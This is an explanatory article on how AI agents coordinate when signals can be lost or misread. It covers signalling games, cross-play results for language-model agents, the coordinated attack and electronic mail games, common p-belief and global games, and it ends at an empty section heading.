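# Coordination between AI agents when their signals can be misread

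## How signals between partners get misread

An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a robot or a piece of software. Agents face a coordination problem when the best action for each depends on what the others do. To work together, they rely on signals. A signal is anything one agent sends or does that a partner uses to decide how to act, such as shouting a warning or slowing a car before a narrow bridge. This problem now has practical importance for AI. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of coding agents built on different firms' language models that write one program together, and driverless cars from different makers that meet on the same road. Because these agents weren't trained together, they may interpret the same signal differently.

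### A game with two states

In his 1969 book *Convention*, the philosopher David Lewis gave the simplest model of a signal. A sender sees which of two states the world is in. A receiver sees only the sender's signal and then picks one of two actions. Each state has exactly one right action. Both players win if the receiver picks it, and otherwise both lose. For example, a lookout on a cliff can see which of two passages, north or south, is free of ice, while a ferry pilot below can see only the lookout's lamp.

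Two plans solve this game perfectly. A lit lamp can mean "north" and a dark one "south", or the other way round. The plans are equally good, but if the lookout uses one and the pilot uses the other, the ferry will hit the ice every time. Each plan is a convention, one of several equally good ways to match signals or situations to actions, which works only if the partners use the same one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the examples of driving on the right in the United States and David Hume's two rowers, who keep time with each other without having agreed to. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) summarizes Lewis's idea as "a self-sustaining regularity that resolves a coordination problem among alternatives". A convention sustains itself because nobody gains by being the only one to abandon it.

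The game also has useless solutions. If the lookout keeps the lamp lit whatever the ice does, the pilot may as well ignore it, and once the pilot ignores it, the lookout has no reason to change. Game theorists call this pooling. Hayler and colleagues saw something similar when they had language models signal with a light bulb whether an animal was a cat or a dog. Several of the models turned the light on for either animal.

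Two partners can succeed without sharing a convention. In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) ran the two-state game 1,000 times with pairs of simulated learners who took both roles and shared no observations except the signal and the reward. Every pair reached the maximum reward, but in about 40% of the runs the partners used the signals in opposite ways. One agent would send a given signal for red and the other for green, and each had learned to act correctly on what the other sent. When a third agent joined, average reward across the runs settled at 0.80 of the maximum, whereas groups that had started with three agents, all free to interact, still scored 0.99 after a fourth joined.

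### Teams with one reward and players with their own

Most tasks take more than one signal and one action. The standard model of a team at work is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, which Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, credit to Bernstein and colleagues (2002). It describes a team with one shared reward whose members each see only their own observations. In symbols it has these parts:

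- n agents, a set S of states of the world, and for each agent i a set Aᵢ of actions and a set Oᵢ of observations
- a transition function T(s′ | s, a), the probability that the world moves from state s to s′ when the agents together take the joint action a
- an observation function Zᵢ(o | s), the probability that agent i observes o in state s
- a reward R(s, a), the same for everyone
- a horizon H, after which the task ends, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less

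Each agent follows a policy πᵢ, a rule that chooses its next action from the history of its own observations and actions. The goal is to find the joint policy π with the highest expected return, J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)], where the sum runs over steps t up to H. The ferry game is a small Dec-POMDP with two agents, in which the lookout observes the ice and the pilot observes the lamp.

Signals are useful when each agent sees only part of the situation (partial observability). Goldman, Allen and Zilberstein (2006) point out in *Learning to communicate in a decentralized environment* that the best plan for such a team is, in the worst case, far harder to compute than the best plan for one agent. The team's problem reduces to the single-agent one if communication is free and the agents understand each other fully, but they lose that advantage when they misread a signal.

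Not all partners share a reward. In the stag hunt each player has a payoff of its own, and cooperating pays best if enough others cooperate and worst if they do not. Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful Who You Trust*, use a version in which N players each choose stag or hare and the stag hunt succeeds if at least M of them choose stag. With two players who both have to join, one player's payoffs are these:

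| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 4 | 0 |
| Hunt hare | 2 | 2 |

Both hunting stag is stable, and so is both hunting hare, because a player who switches alone does worse. The better choice depends on how much a player trusts the partner to hunt stag. If the player thinks the partner will do so with probability p, hunting stag has an expected payoff of 4p and hunting hare gives a certain 2, so stag is better when p is above one half. Coordinating on stag can be harder with more players. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), four players earn 10 each if all of them hunt stag, a hare is worth 3, and a player who hunts stag gets nothing if anyone else doesn't. Stag is then better only if the probability that all three others join is above 0.3. If they decide independently and are equally likely to join, each must be more than about 67% likely to do so.

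The effect of a bad signal depends on the payoffs. In a team, a misreading lowers every member's payoff equally, and nobody can gain by deceiving a partner. In the stag hunt, the loss falls on whoever hunted stag, while a player who hunted hare still gets 2. A player who only doubts the signal may therefore do well to ignore it.

### What partners know about each other

A convention requires more than each partner knowing the rule. The pilot must expect the lookout to follow it, must expect the lookout to expect this, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class whose teacher is going to be late. Every student may know this but think that nobody else does. Once one student announces it aloud, it becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. (A weaker version,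 common p-belief, replaces "knows" with "believes with probability at least p".) In Lewis's account, common knowledge of the partners' intentions is enough to give each of them a decisive reason to follow a convention.

Software agents often acquire conventions without anyone choosing them. In self-play, a designer trains or tests an agent with copies of itself, and the copies settle on whatever works between them. In cross-play, the designer tests pairs of agents that were trained independently or come from different builders. If πᵢ¹ is agent i's policy in the first role, πⱼ² is agent j's in the second, and J is the score for one assignment of roles, their cross-play score is the average over both assignments, ½[J(πᵢ¹, πⱼ²) + J(πⱼ¹, πᵢ²)]. Zero-shot coordination is the task of working with an unfamiliar partner at the first meeting, without having agreed on a convention for that task. Designers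 may agree beforehand on a general training method, but not on what a particular signal, such as a lit lamp, means.

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) introduced the problem of coordinating with partners an agent has not trained with. They used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. The top score is 25. Agents from one training method averaged 23.97 with their training partners but only 2.52 with agents from other runs of the same method. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

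The usual measure of this problem is the difference between average self-play and average cross-play scores, but a large gap can have several causes. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) takes it as a sign that agents rely on arbitrary conventions. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, name two other causes: training that went badly, and policies so brittle that a partner's harmless detour leads to situations they were not trained on. They tested this in Overcooked, a video game about sharing a kitchen. In one layout, agents scored 163 in self-play and 59 in cross-play. Training from more varied starting positions raised cross-play to 140, although the agents still trained only with themselves and so could not have agreed on anything new. The researchers then built kitchens in which only one cook can see the recipe, and there conventions did clash. In the simplest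 of these, agents scored 154 in self-play and −55 in cross-play, and the same varied training raised cross-play only to −17.

Newer systems do much better in these kitchens. Chirra and colleagues had language models write policies as programs and revise them after test runs in self-play. On the layout just described, independently written programs from GPT-6 Astra scored 138 in self-play and 137 in cross-play. But on a layout where partners must invent a convention during play, programs from Claude Opus 5 scored 209 in self-play but 120 in cross-play.

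### Five places where things go wrong

The most familiar cause of misread signals is channel noise, which means that a signal is lost or altered between sender and receiver. A text message sent as "meet at 7" may arrive as "meet at 1", or never arrive. If the signal is an action and the partner misreads what the agent did, this is called a perception error, and it leaves the two with different memories of what has happened between them.

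A signal can also arrive intact and still mislead, because the sender and receiver give it different meanings. This is called convention mismatch. Goldman and colleagues cite NASA's Climate Orbiter, which was lost because design teams exchanged calculations in metric and imperial units without noticing the difference. In Hayler and colleagues' light bulb example, Gemini 3 Pro lit the bulb to mean a cat, after reasoning that nothing favoured either reading, while GPT-5.2 treated "light on" for a dog as the natural convention. Mismatches between language models can also build up gradually. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes messages that drift in meaning over several rounds with no obvious error at any one step.

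Partners can also fail to coordinate because each sees only part of the situation. Goldman and colleagues model a factory in which two controllers route fluid through pumps and valves, and each sees only the inflow from its own duct. Controllers that reason well and agree on what every word means can still open the wrong valves if neither reports its own inflow.

Agents with different descriptions of the task have a deeper problem than agents with different views of the same task, though the two are easy to confuse. The two factory controllers know the same rules but lack facts about the current state. In *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination*, Anwar, Pandian and colleagues (2024) study agents that hold different versions of the problem itself. They give the example of robots from several manufacturers sent to an earthquake zone, each with its own sensors and its own model of the job. Such agents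 start without common knowledge of the task, which work on zero-shot coordination normally assumes.

The last fault is an execution error, in which an agent does something other than what it intended, for example because the factory's pumps and valves fail to respond to a command. The partner sees the action correctly but draws a wrong conclusion about the agent's plan.

Several faults can occur together, and it is hard to tell from the outcome alone which ones did. Liu and colleagues ran a stag hunt in which at least three of five language-model agents had to hunt together to succeed. The simulator reversed some agents' choices, both in the public record and in the action carried out. When it reversed four of the five, the actions carried out met the threshold in 12% of cases, compared with 78% for the agents' original choices. Anyone who saw only the failed hunts would have blamed the agents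 for being unwilling to cooperate, when most of the failures came from the reversals.

It is harder to say how often each fault occurs in working systems. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov report that Cemri and colleagues (2025) examined more than 1,600 records of language-model teams and traced 79% of failures to specification and coordination, not to the limits of the underlying model. That figure combines unclear task descriptions with misunderstood messages, which need different fixes, and newer models have since surpassed the ones studied.

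### How the faults combine

The ferry game shows why the distinction matters. Suppose that the lookout and the pilot hold the same convention with probability q, and that fog flips the signal, so that lit looks dark or dark looks lit, with probability e. (The number e is a very simple noise model, which is the probability distribution of what an agent observes, given what is true.) If the two faults are independent, the pilot steers correctly in two cases. Either the conventions match and the signal survives, or the conventions clash and the fog happens to flip the signal back. The probability of a correct action is therefore

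s = q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e.

With q = 0.9 and e = 0.05 this gives 0.855 + 0.005 = 0.86. Other values behave less intuitively:

| | e = 0 | e = 0.05 | e = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 1 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| q = 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| q = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| q = 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.32 |

When q = 0.5, the quality of the channel makes no difference. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives an example in which robots learn in separate training runs to swerve left or right at random. They crash half the time when they meet, and sharper sensors would not help. When q is below 0.5, a cleaner channel does harm because it delivers the wrong meaning more reliably.

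The formula can also be written as 2s − 1 = (2q − 1)(1 − 2e). The left side measures how much better the pair does than a coin toss, and each kind of error shrinks that advantage by its own factor. If the pilot also swaps the two actions by mistake with probability x, the right side gains a further factor, (1 − 2x). Two errors can cancel because the game has only two signals and two actions, and they would seldom do so with dozens of possible meanings.

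An average success rate of 0.86 can come from different combinations of fog and clashing conventions. Fog affects each message independently, whereas a pair with clashing conventions keeps them until someone notices. Suppose that in one fleet, nine pairs in ten share a convention (q = 0.9) and fog flips 5% of signals (e = 0.05). Those nine pairs succeed 95% of the time, and the tenth succeeds 5% of the time. In a second fleet, every pair shares a convention but fog flips 14% of signals, so the average is the same but every pair succeeds 86% of the time. Sending each message several times would help the second fleet considerably, but in the first it would make the tenth pair fail even more often. The designer therefore has to score the pairs one at a time to find the source of the noise before choosing a remedy.

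## How many confirmations to exchange

If two agents fail to coordinate because of channel noise, the receiver can confirm each message. But a confirmation can get lost too, so its sender may want a confirmation of the confirmation, and so on. How many to exchange depends on whether the agents need a guarantee or only a high probability of success, and on who bears the loss when one of them acts alone.

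### Why no exchange gives a guarantee

Jim Gray introduced the standard example, the coordinated attack problem, in 1978. In the version told by Halpern and Moses (1990) in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, two divisions of an army camp on two hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. They win if both attack at once, but a division that attacks alone loses. Their generals can communicate only by messenger, and a messenger may get lost in the dark or be captured.

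*Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996) describes a variant in which only the first general gets a reliable report on whether the enemy is prepared. An attack can succeed only if the enemy is unprepared, so the second general must receive at least one message before he can sensibly attack.

Suppose the generals want a plan under which they sometimes attack together, never attack a prepared enemy and never attack alone. No such plan exists, and the proof works by removing one message at a time:

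1. Suppose there is such a plan. Of all the nights on which both generals attack under it, take one on which the fewest messages arrive.
2. At least one message arrives that night. Otherwise the second general would attack without having heard anything, and he would do the same when the enemy is prepared.
3. Consider the last message to arrive. Its sender hears nothing afterwards, and so cannot tell whether it got through.
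4. Now change one thing and let the enemy capture that last messenger, along with any who set out later. The sender has seen exactly what he or she saw before, and so still attacks.
5. Under the plan nobody ever attacks alone, so the other general must attack as well.
6. Both generals now attack on a night when one message fewer arrives. This contradicts step 1, so there is no such plan.

The result holds even on a night when every messenger gets through, because a messenger could have been lost. Halpern and Moses explain this in terms of what each general knows. When the first message arrives, the second general knows of the proposed attack, but the first does not know that he knows. His confirmation tells her, but he does not know that it reached her. Each delivery adds one level of knowledge, but a guaranteed joint attack requires common knowledge, which has infinitely many levels. *Common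 knowledge revisited* states the general theorem that where delivery is not guaranteed, nothing can become common knowledge unless it would have been common knowledge without any communication.

Designers can still make a convention common knowledge by building it into every agent before it starts. Halpern and Moses compare this to the meaning of a red light, which is common knowledge among licensed drivers because they all belong to the same community. News that only one agent receives later, such as the state of the enemy, cannot become common knowledge over a lossy channel.

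### What a committed team earns

Few tasks need a guarantee. Morris and Shin therefore ask how well the generals can do on average. The enemy is prepared with probability d, and the channel loses each message with probability e, independently of the others. A joint attack on an unprepared enemy earns 1, a failed attack costs M, and staying put earns 0. Take d = 0.1, e = 0.01 and M = 4. A commander who could give both generals binding orders in advance might compare three plans:

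| Orders | Average payoff | With these numbers |
|---|---|---|
| First general attacks if the enemy is unprepared; second always attacks | 1 − (M + 1)d | 0.500 |
| First attacks if the enemy is unprepared; second attacks if her message arrives | (1 − d)(1 − (M + 1)e) | 0.855 |
| Second attacks if her message arrives; first attacks if his confirmation arrives | (1 − d)(1 − e)(1 − (M + 1)e) | 0.846 |

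The best of these uses a single message. The enemy is unprepared with probability 0.9. In that case, the message arrives 99% of the time, for a gain of 1, and gets lost 1% of the time, for a loss of 4, so the expected payoff is 0.9 × (0.99 − 0.04) = 0.855. A perfect channel would yield 0.9, so being unable to guarantee coordination lowers this team's expected payoff by only 0.045.

Waiting for a confirmation slightly lowers the payoff, because the attack now needs two messages to arrive instead of one. The first general no longer attacks alone when her message is lost, but the second now attacks alone when his reply is lost. Each further confirmation the generals wait for multiplies the payoff by another 0.99, so a plan that needs ten messages has a payoff of only 0.781.

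Sending the same message twice works much better. The second general then misses it only if both copies get lost, which happens once in 10,000 times, and the payoff rises to just under 0.9. If the second general confirms the first message, the first general rarely needs to send another. She sends a second messenger only if she hears nothing, which happens about 2% of the time, and then attacks whether or not she hears back. The odds are the same as when she always sends two copies.

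Morris and Shin conclude that coordination is fairly easy for agents that reliably follow the rules given to them, as processors in a computer network usually do. They add that computer scientists often want a minimum level of performance in every case rather than a high average, so the impossibility proof still matters to them.

### When each general decides alone

The payoffs change if the generals make their own decisions and each cares only about his or her own division. A general who stays put now gets 0, even if the other attacks alone and loses 4. If a general thinks the other will attack with probability q, attacking has an expected payoff of q − 4(1 − q), which is positive only if q is above 0.8. For a loss of M, the threshold is M/(M + 1).

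In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein combined this kind of conflict with automatic confirmations in what he called the electronic mail game. Morris and Shin retell it with the two generals. If the enemy is unprepared, a message goes out to the second general. Every message that arrives triggers a reply, and the exchange ends only when the channel loses one. With e = 0.01 this takes 100 messages on average. One might expect the generals to be very confident by then, but they never attack. The reasoning starts with the general who has heard least:

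- **The second general has received nothing.** Either the enemy is prepared, which has probability 0.1, or it is unprepared and the first message got lost, which has probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. He therefore believes with probability 0.1/0.109, or about 0.92, that the enemy is prepared, and he stays put.
- **The first general has sent her message and received no reply.** Either her message got lost (probability 0.01) or it arrived and the reply got lost (0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099). She believes with probability 1/(2 − e), about 0.5025, that her message got lost, and in that case the second general stays put. The chance that he attacks is at most 0.4975, and she needs 0.8, so she stays put too.
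- **The second general has received one message and nothing since.** Either his reply got lost or it arrived and her next message got lost. He believes with probability 0.5025 that his reply got lost. In that case she is in the position just described and stays put, so he does too.

The same step applies however many messages a general has received. Both generals end up with 0. If they had attacked on the first message and ignored the rest, she would have averaged 0.855 and he 0.891, since he would never have attacked alone.

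Exchanging confirmations until one gets lost does damage because it always leaves someone waiting for a reply that never comes. Before the exchange starts, the first general is 99% sure that her message will arrive. If she then hears nothing, her confidence that it arrived falls to about 50%, however reliable the channel is, because the reply is almost as likely to have been lost as her message.

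The argument also requires the loss from a failed attack, M, to be greater than 1 − e, or roughly at least as large as the gain from success. If the loss were only 0.5, a general would need to be just one-third sure that the other would attack, so the first general would attack despite hearing nothing back.

Delays can cause the same trouble even if every message arrives. In another of Morris and Shin's examples, the first general sends one message, which takes either no time or a few seconds, with equal probability. The generals have no synchronized clocks, and each loses M for every second of attacking alone. If he plans to attack y seconds after the message reaches him, she wants to wait until he has certainly begun, which means y seconds plus the longest possible delay. But he also wants to wait until she has certainly begun. No pair of waiting times satisfies both of them, so neither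 ever attacks. If they were under orders, each would attack on sending or receiving the message, and one division would fight alone for a few seconds at most. (Morris and Shin add that slightly different private readings of the payoffs can cause the same unravelling with no messages at all.)

### Putting a limit on replies

The generals could avoid all this by agreeing that the second general will not reply. The first general then expects no reply, so she remains 99% sure that her message arrived. This is well above the 80% she needs, so she attacks, and the second general also attacks if he receives the message. They attack together with probability 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891.

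Intermediate cases follow from the same reasoning. Suppose the exchange stops after at most K messages. Whoever sends message K expects no answer and is 99% sure that it arrived. Anyone who is still waiting for an answer when the exchange breaks off is in the same position as before and stays put. The generals can therefore attack together only if all K messages arrive, which has probability (1 − d)(1 − e)ᴷ:

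| Most messages allowed | Chance of a joint attack if each general decides alone | Chance under orders to act on the first message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.891 | 0.891 |
| 2 | 0.882 | 0.891 |
| 10 | 0.814 | 0.891 |
| 100 | 0.329 | 0.891 |
| 500 | 0.006 | 0.891 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.891 |

These are the best results that self-interested generals can reach. They might also never attack, because a general who expects the other to stay put does best by staying put too.

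*Beneficial Long Communication in the Multiplayer Electronic Mail Game* (2015) describes this decline as well known for two players, but shows that larger groups may settle on using only a few of the available confirmations. *Three is a crowd* (De Jaegher and Rosenkranz, 2009) describes a worse outcome, in which players can lock one another into requiring many confirmations before anyone acts. A designer who allows long exchanges therefore relies on the agents to ignore most of the available confirmations, so it is safer to limit the number beforehand.

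### Common p-belief

One unanswered message works better than a hundred confirmed ones, although it gives the generals far fewer levels of knowledge about each other. The number of levels is therefore a poor measure of how close they are to common knowledge. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) introduced a better measure, common p-belief. It has infinitely many levels, as common knowledge does, but each level requires only belief with probability at least p.

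Nobody can check an endless list one item at a time, but there is an equivalent definition that needs only two checks. Kajii and Morris (1997), in *Common p-Belief*, set it out as follows. Call an event F *p-evident* if, whenever F happens, everyone believes with probability at least p that it has happened. An event E is then common p-belief if some p-evident event F has happened and, whenever F happens, everyone also believes E with probability at least p. In symbols, let B(E) be the event that everyone believes E with probability at least p. F must satisfy

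F ⊆ B(F) and F ⊆ B(E).

Oyama's lecture slides, *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs* (2015), give a short proof that the two definitions are equivalent. Suppose first that there is such an F. Whenever F happens, everyone p-believes E. Everyone also p-believes F, and F implies that everyone p-believes E, so everyone p-believes that everyone p-believes E. Repeating this step gives every further level. For the other direction, suppose that every level of the infinite list holds, and let F be the event that they all do. Each level implies the ones before it, so the probability that someone assigns to F is the limit of the probabilities they assign to the levels. When F happens, each of these is at least p, so the limit is too, which makes F p-evident.

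Suppose the generals use a single message with no reply. Let F be the event that the first general sent the message and it arrived. When F occurs, she believes it with probability 0.99 and the second general is certain of it, so F is 0.99-evident. Both also know that the enemy is unprepared, so that fact is common 0.99-belief, or in general common (1 − e)-belief. Each general needs only 0.8 to attack, so both can attack.

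If confirmations continue without limit, the fact that the enemy is unprepared is never even common ½-belief. Label each outcome by the number of the lost message, and use 0 if the enemy is prepared and no message is sent. Suppose that some ½-evident event F contains only outcomes in which the enemy is unprepared, and let k be the lowest number in it. The general who should have received message k cannot tell outcome k from outcome k − 1, and gives k − 1 a probability of at least 0.5025. Since k − 1 is not in F, this general gives F a probability below one half, so F is not ½-evident. The argument holds however many messages are delivered, because any such F has a lowest outcome.

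Designers can often rely on approximate common knowledge. Morris and Shin explain that if, under common knowledge of the payoffs, anyone who departs alone from a joint plan does strictly worse, the plan is also stable under common p-belief for some p below 1. How high p must be depends on the payoffs, as with the generals' 0.8.

This holds when agents choose from a finite list of actions, but it can fail when they choose from a continuous range. Morris and Shin imagine the two generals in peacetime, trying to meet on a street with an open-air bar at one end and a restaurant at the other. They prefer to meet at the bar in dry weather and at the restaurant in wet weather. One sees the weather, while the other has a forecast that is wrong with a small probability e. Each general's choice affects their own payoff only through the distance between the two, so each goes to the average of the places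 where the other might be. If one general's dry-weather and wet-weather spots are a distance g apart, the other's best spots are only (1 − 2e)g apart. The best response to those is closer still, and the only stable distance is zero. The generals therefore go to the same spot in all weathers, even if the forecast is almost perfect. They would do better to commit in advance to choosing between the bar and the restaurant, one by the weather and the other by the forecast.

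### When both bear the loss

The unravelling rules out a worthwhile attack only because the generals' interests conflict. In the electronic mail game, the first general would much rather have the second attack alone than do so herself. Suppose instead that both lose M whenever only one of them attacks an unprepared enemy. Staying put is then no longer safe. If the other general attacks with probability q, attacking earns q − M(1 − q) and staying put earns −Mq, so attacking is better if

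q > M/(2M + 1).

With M = 4, the threshold falls from 0.8 to 4/9, or about 0.44. A general who receives no confirmation still believes with probability 0.4975 that the message arrived, which is now high enough to justify attacking. Both generals can therefore attack on the first message, even with endless automatic confirmations, and the chance of a joint attack returns to 0.891. This holds as long as M is below (1 − e)/e, which is 99 here. If M were larger, both generals would stay put, and a commander would order them to do so, because attacking on the first message would lose more on average than it gained.

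Morris and Shin derive a more general result from a theorem by Kajii and Morris. If the generals start from the same probabilities and update them correctly, they can attack together with probability at least 1 − (M + 1)d under any system of messages, however badly designed. This lower bound is only 0.5 when d = 0.1, but it rises to 0.95 when d = 0.01. A team that shares its losses can therefore tolerate a poor messaging system as long as the action is usually the right one.

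Binding orders also solve the problem, even if the generals have different interests. A worthwhile attack is impossible only when the generals' interests conflict and they can reconsider after the messages have gone out. Teams with one shared reward, as in a Dec-POMDP, are therefore much less exposed to the problem than agents that work for different owners, unless those owners can bind their agents to a plan beforehand.

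### How much the paradox matters in practice

People settle dinner plans by text message every day, and read receipts don't seem to stop them. The reasons lie partly in how people think and partly in the game itself.

To follow the proof that rules out an attack after 50 messages, a general has to reason through about 50 steps and expect the other general to reason through nearly as many. A general who stops after three or four steps has no reason to hold back after 50 messages. A partner who can reason further but expects this has no reason to hold back either. Joint attacks can therefore still happen even if some players reason without limit, provided there aren't too many such players.

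People may also not keep an exact count. Suppose each general notices only whether at least five messages have arrived, and attacks if they have. When the second general has received five, the first receives her fifth with probability 0.99, and when she has received five, he certainly has too. This puts them in the same position as a single unanswered message would, but it takes ten deliveries. The plan fails if they count exactly, because a general who knows that exactly five have arrived has the usual reason to wait for a sixth.

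Laboratory evidence is mixed. Camerer reported in 2003 that people who played a variant of the electronic mail game coordinated after a certain number of messages, which fits the idea of limited reasoning. But people don't always make good use of a better messaging system. Binmore and Samuelson (2001), in *Coordinated action in the Electronic Mail Game*, studied a version in which players choose whether to send messages and pay for them. It has several stable outcomes, including one in which players ignore all messages and another in which one player sends a single message and both act on it if it arrives. Kawagoe and Takizawa (2012), in *An experimental study of e-mail games with strategic information transmission*, ran several versions in the laboratory to test the prediction that making messages voluntary or costly would lead players to heed them. The results gave little support to this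 prediction and in some cases contradicted it.

Theorists also disagree about how far the paradox depends on the odd rules of the game. Morris and Shin call the endless exchange an "artificial and foolish communication system". But *Faulty Communication* finds that the failure persists with more realistic timing and with more than two players who meet publicly but never all at once. It may also persist when players choose whether to communicate. Designers therefore can't assume that a more realistic system will avoid the problem.

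A more radical view is that common knowledge was never a sensible requirement for coordination. Even a slight doubt about whether the other person heard something destroys common knowledge, so strictly speaking people almost never have it about everyday events, yet they coordinate all the time. On this view, the coordinated attack problem looks insoluble only because it requires certainty. A theory of rational choice may be wrong if it implies that two people can't arrange dinner because their phones confirm receipt.

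Common p-belief is a better candidate than common knowledge for what ordinary coordination needs, and an agent can create it by sending one message over a reasonably good channel. The usual reply is that the original problem requires certainty, so an engineer who has to rule out a lone attack can't settle for making it rare. This is a fair defence of the proof, but it doesn't show that ordinary coordination needs common knowledge.

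The electronic mail game is harder to dismiss, because the generals in it already weigh probabilities. The critics point out that the argument requires common knowledge of how both players reason. Each general wants to be only slightly more cautious than the other, much as a shop wants to charge slightly less than its rival. If neither knows exactly how cautious the other is, both may stop becoming more cautious well before they refuse ever to attack. But this depends on their ignorance. As they learn how the other reasons, they may come closer to never attacking, and even an approximate understanding might be enough for that. Past behaviour is a safer basis for trust. A general who has seen the other attack after one message on twenty earlier occasions can rely on that record without working through the chain of beliefs.

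### When another acknowledgement helps

An acknowledgement almost always helps if its only effect is to make the sender try again when no acknowledgement arrives. The messaging software can handle this without showing acknowledgements to the agents that make the decisions. With e = 0.01 and one retry, a message fails to arrive only once in 10,000 times, so the deciding agent can be 99.99% sure that it got through. Because the agent doesn't see the acknowledgements, a missing one can't make it less sure.

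Making an action wait for an acknowledgement moves the risk of acting alone from one partner to the other, which is worthwhile if the other partner has less to lose. Suppose one program asks another to store a copy of some data and then deletes the original, over a channel that loses 1% of messages. Success is worth 1. Deleting the data when the second program never stored it means a loss of 10, while an unnecessary copy means a loss of only 1. If the first program deletes the data without waiting, the average payoff is 0.99 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.89. If it waits for a confirmation, the average payoff is 0.99² − 0.99 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.97. If the second program also waited for its confirmation to be acknowledged before storing anything, the first program would again risk deleting data that was never stored, and the average payoff would fall to 0.87.

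More generally, let M₁ be the cost when the sender of the request acts alone and M₂ the cost when the receiver does. A committed team should wait for one confirmation if

M₁ > (1 − e)(1 + M₂),

which for a good channel means that M₁ exceeds M₂ by more than about the value of one success. The generals' losses are equal, so they fail this test.

Agents that decide for themselves should also fix the number of messages beforehand, and the partner that loses least by acting alone should send the last one. That partner will act without a reply only if the probability that its message arrives, 1 − e, is at least M/(M + 1), where M is its loss from acting alone. The channel may therefore lose at most one message in M + 1, or 20% when M = 4. If the channel loses 30% of messages, sending two copies of the last message cuts the risk that neither arrives to 9%, which is within the 20% limit.

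## Choosing an action when each agent sees slightly different payoffs

Agents can fail to coordinate even when every message arrives, because each may have to estimate for itself how much joint action is worth. Suppose two delivery firms could open a shared depot, and each has a software agent that decides whether to join. The depot's value depends on demand, which each agent estimates from its own firm's sales. Both estimates are good, but they differ slightly. Economists call this a global game, in which each player gets a private, slightly noisy reading of the payoffs. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993), Carlsson and van Damme showed that even tiny noise can leave such players with only one reasonable way to play.

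### From two equilibria to one cutoff

If both firms join, each gains t. A firm that joins alone has to pay for the whole building, which costs it 1 more, and a firm that stays out gets nothing:

| | Partner joins | Partner stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Join | t | t − 1 |
| Stay out | 0 | 0 |

Suppose first that t is common knowledge. If t is above 1, a firm should join even if the other stays out. If t is below 0, it should stay out even if the other joins. If t is between 0 and 1, the game is a stag hunt with two equilibria, meaning outcomes in which neither firm gains by changing its choice alone. In one, both firms join, and in the other, both stay out.

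Now suppose each agent sees only a reading x, which is t plus a random error. The errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Beforehand, t could have been anything in a wide range, including values below 0 and above 1. The agent's best estimate of t is then x, so joining has an expected payoff of x minus the probability that the partner stays out. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, solve the game by starting from the extreme readings and working inwards:

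1. An agent with a reading below 0 stays out, whatever it expects of its partner.
2. An agent with a reading just above 0 thinks its partner's reading is almost as likely to be below 0 as above it. A partner below 0 stays out, so joining has an expected payoff of about −½ at best. This agent therefore stays out too.
3. Both agents can work this out, so they now stay out at readings up to a little above 0. The same step applies to readings just above the new limit.
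4. The argument also runs downwards from 1. An agent just below 1 thinks its partner joins with a probability of at least about one half, so joining earns about ½ or more.

The two limits meet at one half. An agent whose reading is exactly at a limit k thinks its partner is equally likely to be above or below it, so joining earns k − ½. The upward argument continues as long as this is negative, and the downward one as long as it is positive. In symbols, if the partner stays out below k, an agent should stay out below the x that solves

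x = Φ((k − x)/(√2 σ)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With σ = 0.1, the limits move like this:

| Step | Stay out below | Join above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

After 15 steps, both limits are within 0.01 of one half. More accurate readings make the steps smaller, but the limits still approach one half.

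This cutoff can make both firms miss a gain. When t = 0.3, each firm would gain 0.3 if both joined, but both agents usually get readings near 0.3, stay out and earn nothing. (With σ = 0.1, each joins by mistake about 2% of the time and then usually loses 0.7.) If the readings are very accurate, each firm earns 0.375 on average across all values of t between 0 and 1, compared with 0.5 if both always joined. When t = 0.3 and the noise is tiny, both agents are practically certain that joining together would be profitable, and each is practically certain that the other knows it. But as in the electronic mail game, they are no longer confident after enough levels of "I believe that you believe", and this keeps them both out.

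A team committed to maximizing the firms' total payoff avoids this loss, because each agent also counts the 1 it saves a partner that has joined. Joining then adds t + 1 to the total if the partner joins and t − 1 if it doesn't. An agent at the cutoff k now expects to add k instead of k − ½, so the cutoff falls to 0, the efficient level.

### Risk dominance

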